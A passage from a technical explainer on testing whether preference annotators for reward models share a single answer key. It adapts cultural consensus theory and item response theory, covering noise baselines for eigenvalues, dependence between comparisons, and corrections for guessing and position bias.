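One factor accounts for two groups that disagree on everything, because someone who always chooses the opposite of the key is just as predictable from it as someone who always follows it. Mueller and Veinott found nearly this pattern in the United States Senate, using 19 votes from 2005 and 2006 that the union federation AFL-CIO had selected as important to its members. The first factor accounted for 92% of the variance, 25 times as much as the second. From the ratio alone, one would infer overwhelming consensus,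 but more than half of the loadings were negative because Democrats and Republicans had voted against each other. The single-model claim rules out such opposed groups by requiring β to be positive.

### Better ways to judge the second factor

Requiring a larger ratio makes the test stricter, and some researchers now look for at least 5 to 1. Data from two groups of equal size pass a threshold of t to 1 if the groups' answer keys differ on no more than 1/(t + 1) of the items. Raising the threshold from 3 to 5 therefore lowers the largest difference the test can miss from 25% of items to 17%, and a threshold of 10 lowers it to 9%. Data that include the 10% minority with an unrelated key would still pass at 5.

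A higher threshold also makes the test more likely to reject a single key that does exist, because sampling noise alone can produce factors. If 100 annotators answer 50 items completely at random, the agreement matrix, with ones on its diagonal, has at most 50 positive eigenvalues, which add up to 100 and so average at least 2. The largest should be near (1 + √(100/50))², or 5.8, according to random matrix theory. With 500 items it would be only about 2.1.

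Suppose these 100 annotators do share one key but follow it loosely, with a competence of 0.25, so that each chooses the key response 62.5% of the time. With 50 items, the first two eigenvalues will be about 9 and 5, a ratio of less than 2. With 500 items, they will be about 7 and 2, a ratio well above 3, even though the annotators and their preferences are the same. Since comparisons between two good responses are often close, a developer with few shared items should expect low ratios even if everyone has the same taste.

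So a developer learns more by comparing the second eigenvalue with what noise would produce. The developer first estimates the key and each annotator's competence, then uses this one-key model to generate perhaps 1,000 artificial datasets with the same number of annotators and items and the same missing answers as the real data. If the real second eigenvalue is larger than those of 95% of the artificial datasets, a single key with these competences is a poor explanation. Shuffling everyone's answers is simpler, but it also destroys the shared key, which sets too high a standard for the second factor.

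If two groups of 50 annotators, all with a competence of 0.7, answer 50 items and the groups' keys differ on ten of them, the first eigenvalue will be about 41 and the second about 11. The data therefore pass the 3-to-1 rule even though there are two keys. A one-key model fitted to the same answers would produce a second eigenvalue of only about 3.5, so comparing the two values reveals the second key. The data from the 41 students also pass this stricter test, because their second eigenvalue was 2.71 and noise alone would give about 2.8.

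Some field researchers already check more than the ratio. *Social learning is critical to breastfeeding success*, a study of pastoralists in Namibia, uses a Bayesian version of the theory that allows some questions to be harder than others, and compares how variance is spread in the real answers with how it is spread in answers the model predicts. *Food Salience and the Nutrition Transition in Kiribati* keeps the 3-to-1 rule but adds the typical gap between observed and predicted agreement. That gap also needs a noise baseline, because in the example with ten contested items, sampling error alone would produce a typical gap of about 0.13, and the second key raises it only to about 0.16.

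A second factor that exceeds noise is evidence against the one-key model as a whole. It may come from a subgroup, from annotators who are careful on some topics and careless on others, or from a shared habit of choosing the first response.

Lacy and Snodgrass (2016), in *Analyzing Cultural Consensus with Proportional Reduction in Error (PRE)*, judge the answer key by how well it predicts people's answers. They measure this by the proportional reduction in error, which is the share of guessing errors that a model removes. Guessing between two responses is wrong half the time. If everyone has competence D, the key mispredicts (1 − D)/2 of the answers, so it removes a share D of the guessing errors.

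Proportional reduction in error is easy to interpret and close to what a developer wants to know about a reward model. It also detects groups that disagree on everything, since no single key can beat guessing for both. But it doesn't show why predictions fail. In the example with two groups of 50, the key removes 70% of the errors on the 40 items where the groups agree and none on the other ten, for a total reduction of 56%. A single group with a competence of 0.56 would give the same figure. It is best used alongside the test of the second eigenvalue, to show how much a second key could matter.

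The recovered key may also depend on who took part. Aunger (1999), in *Against Idealism/Contra Consensus*, tested the theory on interviews about food taboos with 450 people from the Ituri Forest in central Africa. He drew random samples of different sizes from one ethnic group, and the answers the method identified as consensual varied almost as significantly between samples as between ethnic groups. He could also pick subsamples that failed the consensus criteria, even though he found evidence of consensus in his other analyses.

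Aunger concluded that the method can't reliably identify what a group believes, but his procedure is a useful check for developers. If two groups are equally large, the answer key on contested items depends on which group has a slight majority in the sample. Repeating the analysis on random halves of the annotators will show which answers keep changing, and therefore which items are worth reading.

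### Factoring items instead of annotators

Psychologists usually apply factor analysis the other way round, correlating items across people to see whether those who give a certain answer to one question tend to give a certain answer to another. With preference data, the resulting factors mean something different from those found by correlating annotators, and they are easy to misread.

In a factor analysis of annotators, the first factor is the answer key they share, so one dominant factor is a sign of consensus. A factor analysis of items removes the key, because correlations between items depend only on how annotators deviate from the average response to each item. If all annotators share one reward function and are equally careful, those deviations are random and the items are uncorrelated. One dominant factor among items therefore suggests that annotators differ along one main dimension.

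In the example with ten contested items, the choices on any two of those items correlate at 0.49, positively or negatively, because knowing how someone chose on one reveals their group. The 40 uncontested items are uncorrelated. The first eigenvalue among the items is about 6, compared with a little under 3 for pure noise, and the loadings identify the ten items that divide the groups. This analysis complements the other one well because the developer can read those items and see whether they have length, tone or something else in common.

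But differences in competence also produce a factor among items. Careful annotators are more likely to choose the key response on every item, so choices on different items are correlated across annotators. If competence varied as much among 100 annotators as it did among the 41 students, with a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.17, the first eigenvalue for 50 items would be almost 4. That is larger than noise alone would produce, even though all the annotators have the same preferences.

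To tell the two cases apart, the developer can score annotators on the factor using half of the items and then check their responses to the other half. If only competence varies, annotators at the careless end will choose the key response less often, but still at least half the time. If there is a second key, annotators at one end will mostly choose the opposite response on some items.

The literature on item factors offers no ready-made threshold either. In *Methodology Review* (1985), Hattie examined the indices psychologists had proposed for deciding whether a test measures one thing, and found that many lacked a rationale. One book required the first component to account for at least 40% of the variance without explaining why. Hattie thought the most useful indices might be those based on the residuals from a single-trait model. Comparing the second factor with noise follows the same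 approach.

He also discusses an argument that a test can count as measuring one thing even if it draws on two abilities, as long as every item draws on both. Preference data can have this property by accident. If the longer response is also the more formal one in every comparison, preferences for length and formality will appear as one factor, however differently people feel about the two.

### An application to language models

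In *Carefully Considering Culture*, Pothugunta and Lalor (2026) applied cultural consensus theory to language models' survey answers, rather than to choices between responses. They took 146 questions in 12 subject areas from the World Values Survey, which asks people in many countries about subjects such as religion, corruption and trust. They chose ten countries, five with low ethnic diversity and five with high. They put the same questions to ten language models, using six prompts that asked how someone from the country would answer. This gave 60 rows of model answers per country to compare with the human respondents' answers.

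They computed the consensus answers of people and models separately. On corruption, the two matched for 88% of questions in the less diverse countries and 80% in the more diverse ones. But the models agreed with each other more than people did. The first factor accounted for 12 percentage points more of the variance among models than among people in the less diverse countries, and 23 points more in the more diverse ones.

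For well-being in the less diverse countries, the consensus answers matched on only 36% of questions, and the models' share of variance was 31 points lower than the humans' share. Well-being was the only subject where this gap in variance differed significantly between the two sets of countries after correction for multiple testing.

The models' answers on corruption are plausibly more uniform, but the size of the gap is hard to interpret, because six prompts to one model aren't six independent respondents and some subject areas have very few questions. For well-being, the paper lists five, which ask how often the respondent's family has gone without food, safety, medicine, income or shelter. With five questions, correlations between respondents can yield at most four factors, so the first must account for at least a quarter of the variance even if everyone answers at random.

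Pothugunta and Lalor's calculation of competence is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to copy the method. They take the absolute value of each respondent's loading on the first factor and divide it by the 99th percentile of these values. This discards the signs, which are the only warning that two groups gave opposite answers to every question. If half of a country answers 1 to some questions and 4 to others, and the other half does the reverse, the first factor accounts for all of the variance and everyone receives the maximum competence. The consensus answer, an average weighted by competence, is then 2.5 on every question, although everyone answered 1 or 4. The effect on the published results depends on how many loadings were originally negative.

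Dividing by the 99th percentile also hides whether the group agrees strongly or weakly. In the original theory, someone with a competence of 0.3 knows 30% of the answers. If everyone in a group had a competence of 0.3, their loadings would be equal, and the rescaled scores would all be close to 1. The scores can still rank people and models who were analysed together.

Pothugunta and Lalor say that cultural consensus theory has had limited use in machine learning, and they give a classifier that infers gender from names as an earlier example. Survey answers are also easier to test than preference data because all respondents answer the same questions. A developer who applies the test to comparisons of model responses should report the signed loadings and the noise baseline along with the eigenvalue ratio.

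## When comparisons are not independent or not alike

The test for a single answer key assumes that comparisons are independent and equally difficult. Preference data rarely meets these assumptions. Developers often turn one ranking into several comparisons, and they mix close choices with easy ones and programming questions with requests for personal advice. Dependence between comparisons can seriously distort the test's results. Unequal difficulty affects them surprisingly little, as long as people differ in the same way across topics.

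### Two kinds of independence

Psychologists analyse tests with item response theory, a family of models that predict each answer from the person's ability and the question's difficulty. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Item Response Theory*, set out two independence assumptions behind these models. One is that different people's answers are independent of each other. The other, local independence, is that once we know a person's ability, their answer to one question doesn't help us predict their answer to another.

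In consensus theory, Romney and colleagues formally assume that, given the answer key, all answers are independent, both across informants and across items. But their explanation mentions only that informants answer independently of one another. A developer who relies on the explanation might make sure that annotators work alone but never check whether answers to different items are independent.

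Annotators who work alone may still not choose independently. If the guidelines tell everyone to prefer the shorter response when in doubt, agreement will rise, and part of the answer key will come from the guidelines. Analyzing the choices can't separate a taste that annotators share from a rule they all learned, so the dataset needs some annotators who never saw the guidelines. If two agencies train their staff differently, the agreement matrix will show two groups even if their tastes are the same, so the dataset should also record which training each annotator received.

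Linacre (1997), in *Investigating Judge Local Independence*, examined well-trained judges who had separately rated examinees' writing. The usual fit statistics looked normal. Linacre measured how far each pair of judges departed from the model's predictions in the same direction, and did the same for simulated judges who were independent. The simulated values centred on zero. Among the real judges, no pair fell below zero and one exceeded a full score point. The judges may have been conforming to a shared way of rating, or some performances may have had strengths that the model did not account for. Either way, each extra rating added less information than the model assumed, so the model's standard errors were too small.

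If the errors of any two annotators correlate at 0.1, ten annotators provide about as much information as five independent ones, since 10 / (1 + 9 × 0.1) ≈ 5.3. With the same correlation, a thousand annotators provide slightly less information than ten independent ones.

### How one judgment becomes several items

When an annotator ranks responses A, B, C and D, the developer extracts six comparisons from that one ranking. These comparisons aren't independent, because someone who puts A above B and B above C must also put A above C. An annotator who misreads A and ranks it last instead of first gets three comparisons wrong.

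The three pairs from each best-of-four choice in Community Alignment are also not independent. Two annotators who pick the same response match on all three pairs. If they pick different responses, they share only the pair between their two picks, and they disagree on it. People who pick at random still match on half of their shared pairs on average, but the variance of their matches minus mismatches is twice what independent pairs would give. A developer can avoid this problem by coding each choice as one item with four options.

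Comparisons can also depend on each other because they share a prompt. *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods* (2018) describes a similar dependence in reading tests, where answers to questions about the same passage remain correlated even after the model accounts for reading ability. Psychologists call a group of questions that share a stimulus a testlet. In preference data, the prompt takes the place of the passage. An annotator who thinks that "Pretend you are a postgresql server" calls for a command prompt will favour that kind of response in every comparison on that prompt.

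Comparisons within a conversation are also dependent, because what an annotator sees next depends on what they chose before. According to *Bayesian Analysis of Dynamic Item Response Models in Educational Testing* (Wang, Berger and Burdick, 2013), local independence fails in computer-adaptive tests, which select each question using earlier answers. In preference data, this dependence can hide disagreement. Suppose two groups never make mistakes, disagree on 20 of 100 opening prompts, and would disagree again at the second turn of those 20 conversations but nowhere else. If each conversation continues from the chosen response, members of different groups see the same second turn only in the 80 conversations where they agreed at first. Over both turns, they agree on 160 of the 180 comparisons they share, or 89%, although they disagree in a fifth of the conversations.

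### What 150 comparisons are worth

Suppose two annotators each judge 150 comparisons, made up of 25 prompts with six comparisons each. For every comparison, we record whether they matched. If ρ is the correlation between matches on the same prompt, n the number of comparisons and m the number per prompt, the effective number of independent items is

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

With ρ = 0.5, the 150 items are equivalent to 150 / 3.5, or about 43, independent items. When the true agreement coefficient is near zero, its standard error is 1 divided by the square root of the number of independent items, so it rises from 0.08 to 0.15. If all 150 items were independent, an observed agreement of 0.2 would be 2.5 standard errors from zero, which is fairly strong evidence that the annotators have something in common. With the equivalent of 43 independent items, the same agreement is 1.3 standard errors from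 zero and could easily be due to chance.

| Correlation within a prompt | 150 comparisons are worth | Standard error | One ranking of four is worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 independent items | 0.08 | 6 single comparisons |
| 0.09 | 104 | 0.10 | 4.2 |
| 0.5 | 43 | 0.15 | 1.7 |
| 1 | 25 | 0.20 | 1 |

Two people who rank four responses at random produce the correlation of 0.09, because each person's ranking must be internally consistent. Real annotators can easily exceed it. The correlation reaches 0.5 if the two people's rankings are identical or exactly reversed, equally often, on about 45% of prompts and unrelated on the rest. This could happen when one quality, such as length, decides the whole ranking.

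The last column can guide data collection. With a correlation of 0.5, asking for a ranking of four responses is efficient only if it takes an annotator less than 1.7 times as long as a single comparison on a new prompt. With a correlation of 0.09, that limit rises to about four times as long.

### Clusters that look like subgroups

Dependence between comparisons also enlarges the factors that arise by chance. If 100 annotators have nothing in common, the largest eigenvalue of their agreement matrix should be about 3 with 150 independent comparisons. If the 150 comparisons instead come from 25 prompts, with six comparisons per prompt and a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, it should be about 7. A developer who ignores this clustering when calculating the noise baseline would mistake a second eigenvalue of 6 for evidence of a second answer key.

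A single prompt can create an apparent subgroup. Suppose a dataset has 18 prompts with four responses each, which give 108 comparisons, and one prompt with nine responses, which gives 36. All annotators share a key on the 18 prompts. On the last one, half of them take the request literally and half take it as a joke, so they rank its responses in opposite orders. Their keys now differ on 36 of 144 comparisons, or 25%, and the eigenvalue ratio is 3 to 1, the same as for two groups who disagreed on a quarter of the comparisons across all prompts. If the developer repeats the analysis without that prompt, the second factor disappears. Leaving out each prompt in turn is an easy check, and it also shows which prompts to read.

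Geneticists face the same problem when they look for subpopulations by factoring the similarities between individuals, because people tend to inherit neighbouring DNA markers together. Patterson, Price and Reich (2006), in *Population Structure and Eigenanalysis*, developed formal significance tests for these factors and proposed using regression to remove what each marker shares with others nearby. They also described a "phase change" in which weak divisions are practically undetectable until there is enough data. The detection threshold is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of independent markers. Clustering therefore makes real subgroups harder to find, as well as making false ones more likely. By the same reasoning, having 43 effective items instead of 150 nearly doubles how strong a real division must be to be detected.

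### Correlating what the model leaves unexplained

Overall fit statistics are a poor guide to dependence. Linacre notes that if a test includes the same question twice, each copy predicts the other too well and both seem to fit better than expected. A more direct check is the Q3 statistic, which the psychometrician Wendy Yen introduced in 1984. To apply it to preference data, a developer would:

1. fit the one-key model and predict each annotator's probability of choosing the key response on each item;
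2. subtract the prediction from the actual choice, so that with a prediction of 0.8, choosing the key response leaves a residual of +0.2 and choosing the other leaves −0.8;
3. correlate the residuals for each pair of items across the annotators who judged both.

If the items are locally independent, the correlations should be close to zero, though they tend to be slightly negative because the model estimates each person's competence from the same answers it then predicts. Yen suggested adding 1/(L − 1) to correct for this, where L is the number of items. The correction is negligible for 150 items but 0.11 for ten.

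The same calculation can also correlate two annotators' residuals across items. *Table 23.99 Largest residual correlations for items*, in the manual for Winsteps, a program for fitting such models, covers both uses. A high correlation between two annotators means that they share something beyond the common key, such as a subgroup, a training session or answers that one copied from the other.

Christensen, Makransky and Horton (2017), in *Critical Values for Yen's Q3*, found no single threshold for residual correlations that suited every dataset, and recommended judging each correlation relative to the average. Some researchers have taken a rule of thumb from that paper's simulations. *Rasch analysis for development and reduction of Symptom Questionnaire for Visual Dysfunctions*, for example, treats two questions as dependent if their residual correlation is more than 0.2 above the average.

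That rule would work badly for 150 comparisons and 100 annotators. The standard error of each correlation is about 0.1, so roughly 250 of the 11,175 pairs of items would exceed the limit by chance. With 1,000 annotators, hardly any would. It would be better to base the limit on the artificial one-key datasets already used to judge the second eigenvalue. Their items are independent by construction, so they show how large the correlations get by chance.

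A developer who already suspects that items sharing a prompt are dependent can run a more sensitive check by comparing the average residual correlation of the 375 same-prompt pairs with that of the other 10,800 pairs. Averaging can reveal dependence too weak to show in any single pair. It also helps when the data are sparse and few annotators have judged both items in any given pair.

### A test on rubric criteria

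*Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) reports this kind of test for a system that trains language models. Its data are judgments by another language model, GPT-5.5, rather than human choices. Each prompt has a rubric, a list of criteria such as required facts or errors to avoid, and GPT-5.5 judges whether a response meets each criterion. The statistical model being tested treats responses as test-takers and criteria as questions, and it assumes that a single hidden quality explains which criteria a response meets.

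The researchers used 48 responses for each prompt. To test a pair of criteria, they estimated each response's quality from all the other criteria, so that the pair couldn't influence the estimate, and then correlated what the estimate left unexplained in the two criteria. They also generated ten artificial datasets per prompt in which local independence held exactly and analysed them the same way.

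The residual correlation averaged 0.045 in the real data and 0.061 in artificial datasets that had no dependence. Errors in estimating quality from a limited number of criteria leave some correlation behind, so the 0.045 is not evidence of dependence.

Across the four datasets, the fitted quality explained 73% to 85% of the dependence between criteria, measured as mutual information. Most of the surplus positive dependence was between criteria with similar wording. Among the most similar pairs, the share with an unusually high residual correlation was 3.4 to 11.9 percentage points above the artificial baseline, while among the least similar pairs it was within 0.7 points of that baseline.

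Yazdani and colleagues take the results as support for their model, but the support is qualified. About 14% of pairs fell outside limits that only 5% would exceed under independence, and more of these pairs had negative correlations than positive ones. A negative correlation means that a response that met one criterion was less likely to meet the other than its quality would suggest. Some criteria may conflict, as demands for detail and brevity would, and the researchers suggest that a model with several quality targets could handle such cases.

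The study doesn't test whether people share a reward function, but a developer could apply its method to human comparisons. The developer would then look most closely at pairs that share a prompt or a response, rather than pairs with similar wording.

### Allowing for the clusters

To get realistic standard errors, the developer can resample whole prompts by drawing 25 at random from the original 25, with repeats allowed, keeping every comparison for each one, and recalculating the agreement coefficients. The standard deviation of each coefficient over 1,000 repetitions is its standard error. Yazdani and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals this way. With only 25 prompts the intervals will be rough, but much better than those from resampling the 150 comparisons individually. For the same reason, splits into training and test data should keep each prompt's comparisons together.

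The second factor needs a noise baseline that preserves the clusters. One way to build it is to take the residuals from the one-key model and toss a coin for each annotator on each prompt to decide whether to reverse the signs of all that annotator's residuals on that prompt. This keeps the dependence within prompts but removes any tendency for the same people to side together across prompts. If the real residuals have a larger leading factor than 95% of the randomized sets, the division recurs across prompts, as a subgroup difference should. The split over the prompt with nine responses would fail this test, because reversing signs only reassigns people to its two sides and leaves the factor just as large.

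A testlet model builds the clusters into the analysis. The log-odds that annotator j chooses the key response on item i, which belongs to prompt q, become

θⱼ − bᵢ + γⱼq

where θⱼ is how closely the annotator follows the key in general, bᵢ is the item's difficulty, and γⱼq is how much more or less closely this annotator follows the key on this prompt. As *Using JAGS for Bayesian Cognitive Diagnosis Modeling* (2017) explains, the variance of γ measures the size of the cluster effect. If it is zero, the ordinary model is enough. Testlet models are a special case of bifactor models, which have one general factor and a separate factor for each cluster. Once each prompt has its own factor, the developer can ask whether a second general factor is still needed.

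When comparisons share responses, a more suitable variant gives each annotator j a personal deviation u for each response, so the log-odds of choosing A over B become βⱼ[r(x, A) − r(x, B)] + uⱼA − uⱼB. An annotator who particularly likes A will then be more likely to choose it over each of B, C and D.

These effects can represent more than prompts. Wang and colleagues studied 1,983 Mississippi students who took repeated reading tests. They included one effect for the article a student was reading and another for the day, since health or mood might affect every answer that day. They made each student's article effects sum to zero within a day to keep them distinct from the day effect. An analysis of preference data could include a similar effect for each annotation session. *A Doubly Latent Space Joint Model for Local Item and Person Dependence* (2016) models dependence between questions and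 dependence between people together.

Testlet effects are less suitable when one answer directly constrains another. *Markov Network for Modeling Local Item Dependence in Cognitively Diagnostic Classification Models* (2017) draws on an older distinction between "surface" dependence and dependence caused by an unmodelled hidden variable. An annotator's interpretation of a prompt is a hidden variable, which a testlet effect can capture. Comparisons taken from a single ranking constrain each other logically, which is closer to surface dependence. A model can avoid this dependence by treating the whole ranking as one outcome.

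The simplest remedy is to keep one randomly chosen comparison per prompt. In the example, this leaves 25 comparisons and a standard error of 0.20, compared with 0.15 from a correct analysis of all 150. Repeating the draw many times and averaging the results recovers some of the lost precision. For new data, 150 comparisons on 150 different prompts would reduce the standard error to 0.08.

### When some comparisons are easier than others

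Item homogeneity, the assumption that an annotator's competence is the same on every item, looks even less realistic for preferences than local independence does. Romney and colleagues call it a strong assumption because it implies that all questions are equally difficult. They say it might be enough in some situations to make the weaker assumption that people who do better on one part of the questions also do better on another. They report that the analysis has been "very robust in practice" under the stronger assumption.

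The Bradley-Terry model lets us check that claim for preferences. With g for the reward gap and t for the annotator's noise, which is 1/β, the earlier formula for competence, or expected agreement with the key, becomes

2σ(g/t) − 1 = tanh(g/2t)

Suppose half the items have a gap of 1 and half a gap of 4, and that half the annotators are careful (t = 0.5) and half are noisy (t = 2). Expected agreement with the key is then:

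| | Gap of 1 | Gap of 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Careful annotator | 0.76 | 0.999 |
| Noisy annotator | 0.24 | 0.76 |

Competence varies from item to item, especially for the noisy annotators. To get the expected agreement between two annotators, we multiply their competence values on each kind of item and average the products. This gives 0.79 for two careful annotators, 0.47 for a careful and a noisy one, and 0.32 for two noisy ones. A single factor would require the figure for the mixed pair to be √(0.79 × 0.32), or 0.50, so the pattern comes close to fitting a single factor.

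The first resulting eigenvalue is about 42 times the second. With 100 annotators, the second is 1.3, well below the value of about 3 that chance would produce with 150 independent items. The estimated competences are also reasonable, at 0.88 for the careful annotators, which is correct, and 0.55 for the noisy ones, whose true average is 0.50. If all annotators had the same t, unequal gaps would create no second factor, because every pair of annotators would have the same expected agreement. Near-ties, which people answer almost at random, lower everyone's agreement without creating a second factor.

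The test still works here because the same annotators are more reliable on both kinds of item, as the weaker assumption requires. This pattern can break when annotators' reliability depends on the topic. Suppose half the items are about programming and half about poetry. Programmers have a competence of 0.8 on programming and 0.2 on poetry, an equal number of poets have the reverse, and everyone shares the same answer key. Two programmers have an expected agreement of (0.64 + 0.04)/2 = 0.34, and a programmer and a poet have (0.16 + 0.16)/2 = 0.16. The eigenvalue ratio is (0.34 + 0.16)/(0.34 − 0.16), or 2.8 to 1, so these annotators would fail the 3-to-1 rule. With 100 of them, the second eigenvalue would be about 9, too large to dismiss as noise. A developer might well conclude that programmers and poets need separate reward models, even though they differ only in how reliably they judge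 each topic.

Analysing each topic separately shows whether programmers and poets want different answers. Each topic has one factor, on which both groups have positive loadings. Programmers have high loadings and poets low ones for programming, and the reverse is true for poetry. If the poets wanted different programming answers, some of their loadings for that topic would be negative or a second factor would remain within it.

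Pooling topics can also hide a division between groups. Suppose 80% of the items are factual questions on which everyone shares a key, and 20% are jokes, on which two equally large groups have unrelated keys. The keys differ on only 10% of all items, so the ratio is 9 to 1 and the data pass comfortably, even though the ratio for the jokes alone is 1 to 1. Romney and colleagues avoided this risk in Guatemala by analysing questions about contagion separately from questions about hot or cold medicines.

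The number of prompts largely determines how finely a developer can divide the data. Dividing the 25 prompts into five topics leaves five in each, and with a within-prompt correlation of 0.5, the standard error of an agreement coefficient rises to 0.34. With two topics, it is about 0.22.

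## Guessing, careless answers and position bias

Consensus theory assumes that annotators who don't know the group's answer guess, choosing either response with equal probability. Romney and colleagues defined a bias term for people who favour one option when guessing, but left it out of their derivations. They also required competence to be zero or above, which allows for annotators who don't know the group's answer key but not for those who follow a different one. Preference data can violate both assumptions, since annotators may favour whichever response they see first and a minority may have its own answer key.

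### What looks like a guess

An annotator's choice can be close to random because the two responses are nearly tied for everyone, because the annotator doesn't care about the quality that differs between them, or because the annotator didn't read them. Only the last is an error, but the choices look alike in all three cases.

If everyone is torn between two responses, the Bradley-Terry model correctly gives them nearly equal rewards. But if some annotators aren't paying attention, the model underestimates real gaps in reward. With a reward gap of 4, attentive annotators choose the better response 98.2% of the time. If 10% of answers are blind clicks, that falls to 93.4%, which implies a gap of only 2.65. At that rate of blind clicking, even a far better response can't be chosen more than 95% of the time, which limits the fitted gap to about 2.9.

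Easy items, such as those where one response is plainly off-topic, help to separate careless annotators from those who are indifferent to tone. Someone who clicks blindly on 30% of items will choose the worse response on about 15% of the easy ones, while someone who is only indifferent to tone will still choose the better response.

A "no preference" button records indifference directly, but the agreement formula requires one of two answers. Anthropologists have an equivalent problem with "don't know" answers. *An empirical comparison of knowledge and skill*, which measured traditional ecological knowledge, replaced each one with a random yes or no. A developer can likewise replace each "no preference" with a random choice between the two responses, then repeat the analysis with new random choices to check that the result is stable. The original answers are worth keeping, because after the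 replacement an annotator who had no preference looks the same as one who answered carelessly.

### What the correction for chance does

Two people who choose at random between two responses still match half the time. Unless the developer removes this floor, it looks like consensus.

Suppose two equally large groups have unrelated keys and everyone has a competence of 0.8. The formula for match rates then gives 0.64 + 0.36/2 = 0.82 for members of the same group and 0.50 for members of different groups. For two equal groups, the eigenvalue ratio is the sum of these two rates divided by their difference, so the raw match rates give 1.32 / 0.32, or about 4 to 1. All loadings are also positive, so the data wrongly appear to come from a single group. The correction, 2M − 1, turns 0.82 into 0.64 and 0.50 into 0. The ratio becomes 1 to 1, which is correct for two equal groups with unrelated keys.

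Without the correction, purely random answers seem to fit a single reward model even better. If 100 people click at random on 150 items, the first eigenvalue of the matrix of their raw match rates is about 50 and the second is less than 2.

### When guessers favour the first response

The correction assumes that guesses split evenly between the two responses. Suppose two annotators guess on every item but pick the first response 80% of the time. They match on 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68 of items. The correction turns this into 0.36, which is what two annotators with a competence of 0.6 would produce, although both have a competence of 0.

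This happens when both annotators see the responses in the same order, because "pick the first one" is then a key that people can follow without reading. Let gᵢ be the probability that annotator i picks the first response when guessing, and suppose the key response comes first on half the items. The corrected agreement between annotators i and j is then

DᵢDⱼ + bᵢbⱼ, where bᵢ = (1 − Dᵢ)(2gᵢ − 1)

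The second term comes from position bias, and its effect depends on how the bias varies between people. If everyone has a competence of 0.5 and a g of 0.8, there is still one factor, but the estimated competence rises to 0.58. If half of 100 annotators with this competence favour the first response that strongly and the other half favour the second just as strongly, the eigenvalues are 25 and 9. These annotators fail the 3-to-1 rule and seem to form two camps, although they all share the same answer key.

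Position bias can also hide real groups. Suppose two equal groups have unrelated keys and a competence of only 0.3, and everyone picks the first response on 90% of guesses. The ratio is then 8 to 1, even after the correction for chance:

| Two equal groups with unrelated keys | Agreement within groups | Agreement between groups | Eigenvalue ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competence 0.8, even guesses, raw match rates | 0.82 | 0.50 | 4 to 1 |
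| The same, corrected for chance | 0.64 | 0 | 1 to 1 |
| Competence 0.3, 90% of guesses on the first response, corrected for chance | 0.40 | 0.31 | 8 to 1 |
| The same, by the covariance method | 0.09 | 0 | 1 to 1 |

### Removing position bias

The best remedy is to randomise the order of the two responses separately for each annotator. An annotator who guesses then picks response A half the time, whatever their position bias, and the ordinary correction works. Randomising the order once per item for everybody isn't enough, because biased guessers will still match each other.

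*Test Theory Without an Answer Key* (Batchelder and Romney, 1988) provides the covariance method used in the last row of the table for data collected in a common order. The developer codes each choice as 1 if the annotator picked the first response and 0 otherwise. The covariance between two annotators is the share of items on which both picked the first response, minus the product of the shares on which each picked it. For the two people who guess on every item, the covariance is 0.64 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.

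Batchelder and Romney prove that the expected covariance is π(1 − π)DᵢDⱼ regardless of anyone's bias, where π is the share of items on which the key response came first. With a randomised order, π is about a half, so the developer multiplies the covariance by 4 to get DᵢDⱼ. A wrong value of π rescales every entry by the same factor, so the eigenvalue ratio stays the same but the competence estimates are wrong. If π is really 0.9, someone with a competence of 0.8 will appear to have 0.48. *Measuring community norms around women's empowerment in the West Bank* applied the method to 392 survey respondents.

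A developer can also estimate each annotator's bias. In Batchelder and Romney's model, an annotator with competence D and bias g toward the first response picks that response with probability D + (1 − D)g when it is the key response and (1 − D)g when it is not. With D = 0.6 and g = 0.8, those probabilities are 0.92 and 0.32, and their difference equals D.

They tried this on the general-knowledge answers of the 41 students, using ten random sets of four students. A model without bias fitted nine of the ten sets adequately, though adding bias significantly improved the overall fit. The estimates of g varied widely, with a mean of 0.54 and a standard deviation of 0.28. Average competence was 0.56 with bias in the model and 0.53 without it, so ignoring bias did little harm. But these students had no strong shared tendency to answer "true", whereas annotators who all use the same screen layout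 may well share a tendency to pick the response on the left.

Oravecz, Faust and Batchelder describe later Bayesian models that estimate each person's guessing bias along with ability and item difficulty. *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) points out that such a model need not assume neutral guessing, and lets the bias vary. The study of Namibian pastoralists, *Social learning is critical to breastfeeding success*, fitted its model with the R package CCTpack. The package also accepts missing answers, and most preference datasets have many.

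Ratings need different bias terms. *Harnessing Collective Intelligence Under a Lack of Cultural Consensus* (2023) describes shift bias (a tendency to use one side of the scale) and scale bias (a tendency to use either the extremes or the middle). On a slider like PRISM's, one person could score three responses at 20, 50 and 90, while another person with the same taste scores them at 70, 75 and 80. Converting the scores into choices within each turn removes both biases but discards how strong the preferences were.

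### Guessing when items are factored

Psychologists who analyse test questions usually build guessing into the curve for each item. In the three-parameter model, as Chen and colleagues give it, the probability that someone with ability θ answers an item correctly is

c + (1 − c) · e^(d + aθ) / (1 + e^(d + aθ))

Here d sets how easy the item is, a sets how sharply the probability rises with ability, and c is the lower asymptote, the probability for people of very low ability. On a four-option quiz question, c might be 0.25.

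For preferences, choosing the response in the majority's key counts as answering correctly. Setting c to 0.5, the chance that a blind guess matches the key, assumes that nobody reliably prefers the other response, which is part of what the developer wants to test. If the developer estimates c instead, a value near 0.5 means that the annotators who follow the key least are guessing, and a value near zero means that they consistently choose the opposite. With ten such annotators, the standard error of c is at least 0.16 if they are guessing, so the developer should look for a pattern over many items.

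Another common approach is to factor tetrachoric correlations. These assume that each yes-no answer comes from a continuous, normally distributed trait, with "yes" for anyone above a threshold. The tetrachoric correlation is the estimated correlation between the two traits behind a pair of answers. Suppose 90% of annotators choose A on one item and 50% choose A on another, and the same taste determines both choices. The ordinary correlation between the answers is only 0.33 because the splits differ, but the tetrachoric correlation is 1.

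In *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition*, Moran and Whiting (2026) asked 20 language models whether they could answer questions from six benchmarks, and compared the models' yes-no answers using tetrachoric correlations. They didn't use ordinary correlations because these can be low even when two models agree about which questions are harder, if one says "yes" much more often. Tetrachoric correlations allow for this by giving each model its own threshold for saying "yes". If annotators all see each pair of responses in the same order, the threshold can also account for a tendency to pick the first response.

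Random answers distort tetrachoric correlations, and they distort some much more than others. Suppose a single taste determines all choices, so every true correlation is 1, and then each answer has a 20% chance of being replaced by a coin toss:

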